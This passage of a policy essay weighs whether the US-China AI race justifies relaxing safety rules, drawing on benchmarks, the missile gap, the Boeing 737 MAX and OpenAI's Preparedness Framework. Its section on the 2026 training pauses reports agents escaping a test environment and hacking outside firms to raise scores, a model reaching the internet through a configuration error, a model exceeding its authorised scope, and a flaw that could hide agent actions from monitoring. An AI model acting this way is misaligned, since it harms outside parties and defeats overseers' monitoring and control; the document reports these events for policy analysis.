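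Gaps expressed as percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a 3% gap on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. But models with very different abilities can get similar scores when the questions are too easy. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5, but on a harder task, translating working programs into another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

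All these measures are also backward-looking. A government worried about losing its lead needs to know how long the rival will take to reach today's frontier, which could be longer or shorter than the past gap. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027. That 11-month gap is about twice the backward-looking one, though the projection assumes that past trends continue.

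Public tests are weak evidence about unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and a Chinese company could be just as far ahead of its own public releases. Benchmark scores also don't measure how much computing power a country has. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. With that advantage, it could run many more copies of an equally good model, or many more experiments to improve it.

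So the first premise holds in a limited form. China is close behind, probably by four to nine months on broad and cyber measures, and is level only on particular tasks. An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol 30 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. That matters to the race claim because a federal rule can bind both companies at once and leave neither at a disadvantage to the other.

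### Whether China is racing for the same goal

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. He and Stephen Cave had warned in a 2018 paper that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners even if nobody was yet racing.

Chan supports the first point with evidence from Chinese policy. He told Congress that Beijing aims to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build AGI. Its "AI Plus" initiative covers manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and its latest five-year plan prioritizes robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world. Chinese companies have also focused on making models cheap to run and easy to adopt.

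The contrary evidence is substantial. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country's AI industry competitive at a "world-leading level" by 2030 (Futurism, 2026). Chan himself compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project, and the country's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk openly about reaching AGI. JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race".

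These facts fit several overlapping contests. The 2017 plan shows that Beijing wants to lead an industry, but it gives little evidence about whether Beijing wants to build AGI first. The chip programme would help with either aim. Spending is ambiguous too. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chinese developers have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, so their lower spending may reflect a lack of means as much as a lack of ambition.

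A rival can also come close to the leader without sharing its goal. If Chinese companies keep following the American frontier to sell good products, they may reach dangerous capabilities a few months after American companies do, whatever Beijing intends. China's aims matter more to whether it would keep racing if the United States slowed down, and Chinese policy documents do not establish that it would.

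American policy might make China more determined to race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes this as a security dilemma, in which each side treats the other's defensive investment as a threat and responds with more of its own. The argument is plausible, and American export controls offer a partial example. Chan says the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed Beijing to build a chip industry that no longer depends on American technology.

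### Chinese safety rules

China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept security assessments for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. Companies must also register the algorithms behind these services, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Much of this system serves political censorship, and passing the assessments does not show that a model is safe by the standards of frontier safety frameworks.

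Official guidance goes further. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help with weapons, but it is not legally binding. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had signed the voluntary international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

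Tests of the resulting models give mixed results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests and resisted every publicly known attack designed to hijack it while it worked as an agent. But it never refused CAISI's requests to develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Even when safeguards work, users can remove them from an open-weight model.

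Supporters of relaxation can fairly conclude that American rules on biological and cyber misuse require more than Chinese developers now do. But Chinese developers also lose time to regulation, because they have to pass assessments too. American safeguards are still useful even if a Chinese model will later give attackers the same help. On UK AISI's figures, an American developer that dropped its safeguards would give attackers that help four to seven months earlier.

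### What second place costs

Dmitri Alperovitch, an American security analyst, predicts that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. For that to be true, a lead of some months would have to become a lasting advantage. This could happen in several ways, and the evidence for them differs.

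A company can keep an early lead in a market with strong network effects, where a product, such as a telephone network, becomes more useful as more people use it. Arbel and Tokson see few such effects in AI, because customers can switch between models on price and convenience. Airbnb, for instance, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Arbel and Tokson admit there are good arguments on both sides, and the large American lead in revenue suggests that many customers will pay for the best model. Losing that revenue would mainly hurt American companies and their investors.

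Safety measures can also send customers to a rival. The Washington Post describes a company that tried to use commercial AI tools against a cyberattack, ran into safeguards meant to stop attackers, and turned to a Chinese model. This is evidence that a badly aimed safeguard can hinder defenders. The obvious remedy, as with the hospitals in the Halden example, is to give defenders better access.

Leads also shrink when rivals copy. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can speed up copying.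 Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Copying weakens the case for relaxing rules, a point that supporters of relaxing them rarely discuss. If Chinese developers advance partly by imitating American models, then faster American progress also speeds up theirs, and a pause for testing delays what they can imitate. The size of this effect is uncertain. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and credits Chinese researchers with innovations of their own.

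Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that rivals have been unable to match the most advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft for decades, because making them takes huge investment and practical knowledge that can't be downloaded. AI depends on the chips those machines make. A supporter of American leadership could therefore argue that a lasting lead is possible, although a lead based on hardware does not obviously depend on how long a developer spends testing its models.

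The best argument that second place would be disastrous is that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose capability doubles every four months, which is roughly how often the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled recently. A developer six months ahead would then have about 2.8 times the capability of its rival. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean 64 times the capability. The rival would still reach every milestone six months later, but the leader might do a great deal in the meantime, including defeating the rival's cyber defences.

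Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would stay that fast, because returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. As evidence about electricity, they claim that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. That looks like a large overstatement, since Chan says China took four years to add that much. China can still build power plants much faster than the United States, so an electricity bottleneck might favour China once its chips improve.

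They also argue that even very advanced AI might not neutralise a nuclear deterrent, because many of the weapons systems are not connected to networks an attacker could reach. They make this point about an American lead, but the United States has the same protection if China gets ahead. The counterargument is that nobody knows what a system far more capable than today's could do, and a government may reasonably refuse to stake its survival on old assumptions about deterrence.

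The second premise is weak for the commercial contest and unproven for the others. It is strongest if automated research arrives soon, accelerates sharply and gives its owner a military advantage before the rival catches up. No benchmark in the table above measures any of these. A model capable of such research would also be the most dangerous one to deploy without testing, so the same assumptions increase both the loss from coming second and the potential harm from skipping tests, which are the two sides of the break-even condition.

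### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a race before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used a version of that rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Gaither committee, an expert panel, told President Eisenhower that the Soviet threat might become critical by 1959 or early 1960. Newspapers soon reported the committee's conclusions.

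In December 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought it could have 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1962. They based these figures mostly on judgements about what Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

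Eisenhower's critics used the estimates against him. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, accused the administration of understating the danger. The columnist Joseph Alsop published alarming forecasts, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The agencies disagreed. In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the CIA about 150 and the Air Force about 200. The Air Force also stood to gain the most from a larger American missile force.

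Eisenhower had reason to doubt the higher numbers. U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, but they had covered too little of the country to rule one out. He also did not want to reveal the flights, which ended in May 1960 when the Soviets shot down a U-2. That August, an American Corona satellite returned its first film, and satellites soon photographed far more territory than the U-2s had.

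Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he had found no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up American missile programmes. The intelligence agencies did not cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers until September 1961, after more satellite photographs. The Soviets had actually deployed about four ICBMs. Their R-7 missile was large, slow to prepare and expensive to base, and they had chosen to wait for a better one. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was far ahead.

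Estimates of a rival's progress can also be too low. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came years before the date American intelligence considered most likely. AI is easier to measure in one respect, because anyone can test a released model, whereas nobody could count hidden missiles. The estimates of 1958 most resemble today's guesses about unreleased models and secret military projects, where analysts again have to infer what a rival has from what it could build.

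The missile gap episode suggests a test for the race claim. The gap that Kennedy campaigned on turned out to be a large American lead, yet his administration kept expanding the missile force, eventually to 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The United States could no longer justify that expansion by saying it was behind. Likewise, if people say that both a large lead and a small one justify relaxing an AI safety requirement, the size of the lead is not the reason.

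Arguments for speed have persisted despite big changes in the estimated American lead. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* recounts that in 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, treated the United States as the leader but warned that it would probably lose that position within a decade unless it acted. David Sacks later put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". When Kimi K3 seemed to have erased the lead, Axios listed looser oversight as a way to help American developers move faster. These arguments come from different sources, so nobody has necessarily been inconsistent.

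Measuring the lead can't help anyone decide whether to relax a safety requirement if supporters of relaxation treat a large lead as worth protecting and a small one as in danger, because every possible lead then supports the same policy. Their real reason may be that the requirement is too burdensome for the protection it gives. That could be true, but it needs evidence about the requirement. Supporters who do rely on the size of the lead should be able to name a lead at which they would keep the requirement. Opponents who cite a comfortable American lead should likewise say how small it would have to become before they changed their minds.

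## How much time safety rules cost, and whether safer measures would protect a lead

Anyone who wants to relax a safety requirement to protect a lead has to show how much of the lead the requirement uses up. Published figures on this are scarce, and many measure money instead of time.

### What testing and compliance cost

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Halden's two-week test is therefore realistic, although a test that short might have missed the dangerous capabilities found in GPT-4.

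The best-known compliance estimates concern the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to make compliant and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or 5% to 9% of its value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated that a small firm would pay up to €400,000. Most of that would go toward a quality-management system, which many firms already have. Neither estimate covers frontier models or converts the cost into days of delay.

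Governments can also cause delay by acting suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The order came a day after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' guardrails. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Anthropic concluded it had to shut both models down for everyone, and that the public got Fable 5 back only after 18 days. Fortune (2026) reports that officials' concerns about similar capabilities also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The shutdown lasted longer than Halden's test would, and it affected customers who were already using the models.

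### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped a closed environment and hacked outside companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They were trying to raise their test scores, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic held back several pieces of work, each time after signs that AI systems were exceeding their limits or could do serious damage if they did.

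| Developer | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
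| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the first pause, citing the July attack and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic described its own pause in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

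The competitive effect of these measures is largely unknown. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total in weeks or dollars. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) forecast that the August pause might put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Astra reached its first customers in early September, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that its release date had been unclear even before the delay, so outsiders cannot work out how late it was. None of these accounts identifies a customer or a technical advance that OpenAI lost to a rival because it paused.

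The pauses are also a poor measure of how much time safety requirements normally take. OpenAI had been monitoring its riskiest training runs, but not every run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards the company already used on released products would have prevented the July attack. If so, much of the time was lost because OpenAI had left out a safeguard, and a developer that applied the same controls from the start might have lost less.

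OpenAI did publish a figure for the continuing overhead of its expanded monitoring, which uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of trained models) that it monitors. If monitored inference makes up half of a developer's computing, the same budget would pay for about 9% less work. If research progress depended entirely on computing power, the developer would fall behind by almost five weeks a year, more than twice the length of the August pause. That assumption is pessimistic, since progress also depends on ideas and staff, but it shows how a permanent overhead can cause more delay than a widely reported pause.

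### When delays add up

Suppose Halden has a four-month lead, or about 17 weeks, and that the two-week weapons test applies to every new model. Its rival doesn't run the test but otherwise works at the same speed. One test leaves Halden 15 weeks ahead. How much each later test shortens the lead depends on how much of Halden's research stops while the testers work.

Let L be the original lead, d the length of each test and f the share of research that stops during it. When Halden releases its nth model, its remaining lead is

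L − d − (n − 1) × f × d.

The first d is the wait before the current release. The last term adds up the research time that earlier tests cost.

| Release | No research stops (f = 0) | A fifth stops (f = 0.2) | All research stops (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15 weeks | 15 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 4th | 15 weeks | 13.8 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 8th | 15 weeks | 12.2 weeks | 1 week |
| 9th | 15 weeks | 11.8 weeks | 1 week behind |

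If Halden's researchers start on the next model while the testers examine the last one, every release comes two weeks late but the delay never grows. If everyone waits, the ninth test puts the rival ahead. Multiplying two weeks by the number of releases assumes that everyone waits, as in the right-hand column, but real developers rarely stop all work. Even in August, OpenAI continued with smaller training runs. However, requirements that cover training and internal use, as OpenAI's new ones do, raise f. The loss disappears if a law holds the rival to the same rules.

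A short delay can still matter if the stakes are high enough. Suppose Halden expects to automate AI research 17 weeks before its rival, with a standard deviation of six months in the forecast. Assuming a bell curve, the rival has about a 26% chance of getting there first. If a safety test stops all research for two weeks, that chance rises to about 28%. Under the break-even condition, if the rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, the test must reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points to be worth the delay, which is a lot for one test. If only a fifth of the research stops, the required reduction falls to about half a point. These numbers are invented, but supporters of relaxation would need real ones to establish premise 3.

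### What safety work costs and what it catches

Safety work slows some things down. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence. In August a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

The same work also found faults. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it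 had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified the repairs. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Some evidence suggests that models improved as well. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July attack with decoy targets and removed its usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI was testing its own models, and the tests do not separate the effect of the pause from other changes in training. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits, which suggests that a good result for one model may not carry over to the next.

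Claims that safety speeds up adoption have less support. Egan and colleagues call risk management a "prerequisite" for progress because it sustains public trust and prevents setbacks, but apart from the comparison with nuclear power, they mostly assert this. Dario Amodei describes a more specific mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice once those recruits told them it was the reason. He also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He gives no figures for either claim. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

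Premise 4 requires the harm avoided by staying ahead to exceed the added risk. Nobody has measured either one well enough to show whether it generally does. The 2026 incidents show that the added risk is not zero, at least when the relaxed rules cover monitoring and containment. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's judgement, and the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

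### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators have documented the effect of competition on safety review much more fully in aviation. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. The following July, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing set aside the idea of designing a new aircraft and within weeks launched the MAX, an updated 737. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

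In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transport committee concluded that financial pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the MAX's schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, so it had a strong reason to play down new features such as MCAS. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about this result.

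The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding employees who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and had not fully understood how the system had changed.

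Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. Airlines had received their first MAX about 16 months after Airbus's first A320neo, so the grounding lasted longer than the delay Boeing had been trying to limit. Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018, slightly more than Airbus. In 2019 it delivered 380 and Airbus delivered 863. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, and a year later it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA's evaluators.

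Official reviews differed on whether the certification system was to blame. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound, and that certifying the MAX as a new plane would not have made it safer. That is a reason to be careful about drawing lessons about certification from the MAX, but it doesn't account for the withheld simulator result.

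The case is a limited guide to AI. It is a single example, remembered because it ended badly, and there are fewer reports of projects that skipped a safety step without an accident. Boeing also risked losing sales rather than its country's security, so one side of the break-even condition was far smaller than it would be in a military race. Aviation regulators could ground the plane and trace the crashes to a design fault, so Boeing paid for much of the damage. An AI company whose model helped an unidentified attacker might never have to pay. The case is relevant to AI because Boeing's staff judged a product whose delay would hurt the company, and frontier developers still do much of their own safety testing.

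### Ways to save time without relaxing rules

Premise 5 fails if a safer measure can save as much time as relaxing the rule would. In Halden's case, that measure would have to save two weeks, whether or not that wins the race.

More staff can speed up some safety testing. If two specialists need ten working days to run 20 one-day checks, four can finish in five. Hiring does not shorten a test with a fixed length, such as a trial that follows volunteers through two weeks of laboratory work. For government testing, Egan and colleagues recommend giving CAISI enough money to act as the federal centre of technical expertise on AI. They also want officials to prepare for AI emergencies so that they can respond faster. Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with powers short of a shutdown. He expects critics to say that industry or political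 pressure would capture the agency, so he thinks it would need protection from both.

Testers can also start before training ends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that each company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, covering training processes as well as finished models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. If evaluators already know a model when training finishes, they may need to repeat only the most important tests on the final version. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. But thezvi thinks neither company has given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

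Protecting model weights preserves far more than two weeks of a lead if it prevents a theft. It also reduces misuse, so it largely avoids the usual trade-off between speed and safety, although tighter security can slow a company's own researchers. Amodei wants stronger protection against theft and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

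He also supports export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to data centres abroad where Chinese companies could rent advanced chips they could not buy. Four days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, estimated that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He was defending his government's policy, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives no evidence for the estimate. But if Bessent is even roughly right, chip controls protect the American lead far better than dropping a two-week test would.

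Controls have drawbacks too. Bessent acknowledged that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could still buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rules. Restrictions also make it harder to negotiate with the government they target, which matters if both countries need to slow down together.

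### Agreed slowing

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post by thezvi, counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they asked for a way to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, by Fist and Khan, reports that the number later passed 1,300 and that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support.

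Amodei's September essay went further and called for slower progress now, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the July attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. His first step is the evaluators. The second is an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. It needs government help, because competitors that jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

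In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This counters the argument that alignment research needs rapid progress in capabilities, at least for the next stage. If today's models already contain more problems than researchers have time to study, researchers don't yet need newer models.

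Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless China also slows down or cannot advance without American models to copy. Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind. If American companies took an extra year and their Chinese rivals did not slow down, the lead would be gone before the year was over. Chip controls and fewer opportunities for distillation might extend the lead, but nobody has shown that they would extend it enough to last the year. A few weeks of testing per release would cause a much smaller delay.

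Bessent raised this objection in September. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is a serious argument against a long American pause that China does not join. It is weak evidence about whether China would accept a joint pause, and it does not apply to a test that lets research continue.

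Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers saw Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, though he treats its worries as sincere. He also reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook" and that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that suspicion easy to understand. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Doing so would reduce misuse by customers but would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during an internal test.

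thezvi thinks Amodei gives too much weight to China, whose developers might not advance the frontier on their own, and doesn't adequately explain why he believes companies can build such systems safely. In November Amodei again rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed federal legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to control how fast the frontier advances.

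The US and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). Bessent announced afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the same summit (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

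At the start of December 2026, only the first of Amodei's three steps was under way in the companies, and the governments had announced no limit on how fast either country could train or release models. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Even if they wanted such a limit, each would need a tool to check the other's secret training, which the employees' letter had asked for in July.

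## Company policies that let safeguards depend on competitors

While governments discuss a joint slowdown, some frontier developers have put in writing what they may do if their rivals are less careful. The most detailed clauses are in the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies rely on marginal risk, which can mislead even when a developer calculates it correctly.

### How marginal risk works

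Marginal risk can be written as a subtraction, which assumes that every other developer carries on as before. If R(S) is the risk when all the developers in group S are active, developer i's marginal risk is

R(S) − R(S without i).

Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. Each can call its one point small beside the other four, but that point still means 10,000 expected deaths, as it would if the developer had no competitors. If five more developers enter and add the same risk, each one's share falls from a fifth to a tenth, which makes it look less responsible even though the total added risk doubles from five points to ten. The bandits in Glover's example, who each took one bean from every bowl, ignored their own contribution in much the same way. Each developer's decision should depend on how its own point compares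 with the benefits of its release and the cost of preventing the harm.

The risks in this example add up, which is realistic for systems that might escape their developers' control, because one company's runaway agents don't replace another's. Misuse can work differently. Suppose an attacker needs help from only one model, and the chance of catastrophe is five percent as long as any of the five models is available. Each developer's marginal risk is then zero, and each is right that withdrawing its model alone would achieve nothing. Withdrawing all five would eliminate the risk, so only a rule or agreement that binds all five developers would help.

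Most real cases fall between these two. Models differ in capability, and attackers do not always find the best alternative. A developer that relies on marginal risk therefore has to show that an attacker could get equivalent help elsewhere and that attackers are the main danger.

### OpenAI's section 4.3

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development of a Critical model.

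Section 4.3 allows OpenAI to adjust those safeguards if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then change its requirements in that capability area, but only if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
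- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Because the clause covers development as well as release, a rival's unreleased model could count. But outsiders can rarely inspect such a model, so OpenAI would struggle to rigorously confirm anything about it. Open-weight models are much easier to assess, since anyone can test them and users can remove their safeguards. Chinese open-weight models have recently trailed the best American models in cyber capability by four to seven months. A rival's system could therefore meet the clause's opening condition within months of an American model crossing a threshold.

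In practice, most of the protection comes from the requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase. OpenAI judges this itself, and the framework gives no figure for a meaningful increase. The clause also covers AI self-improvement, where much of the danger comes from losing control of a system. A careless rival does not reduce the harm that OpenAI's own system could do if OpenAI lost control of it, so a sound assessment would rarely support weaker safeguards there.

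Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The relevant clause in OpenAI's policy covers Critical systems, but it concerns how strong their safeguards must be, and OpenAI's would have to remain stronger than the rival's. If the rival had none, even weak safeguards would meet that requirement.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and may decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

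### Rivals in OpenAI's ordinary decisions

Section 4.2, which gets less attention but may matter more, lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. One factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group looks at other companies' models that have crossed a threshold and at any public evidence of their safeguards.

None of the conditions in section 4.3 applies to this step. The group does not have to confirm rigorously what a rival has done, and OpenAI does not have to announce an adjustment or have stronger safeguards than the rival. If the group accepted a weaker filter because a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, OpenAI could treat that as an ordinary finding that the filter is sufficient and never invoke section 4.3.

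Several points count against reading section 4.2 as a loophole. Other deployments are only one of four factors the group must weigh, along with the model's capability, the threat and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise it. A safety team also needs to know what attackers can already get elsewhere, if only to understand which of its own safeguards are useful. But the framework does not distinguish between using that knowledge to understand a threat and using it to accept more risk.

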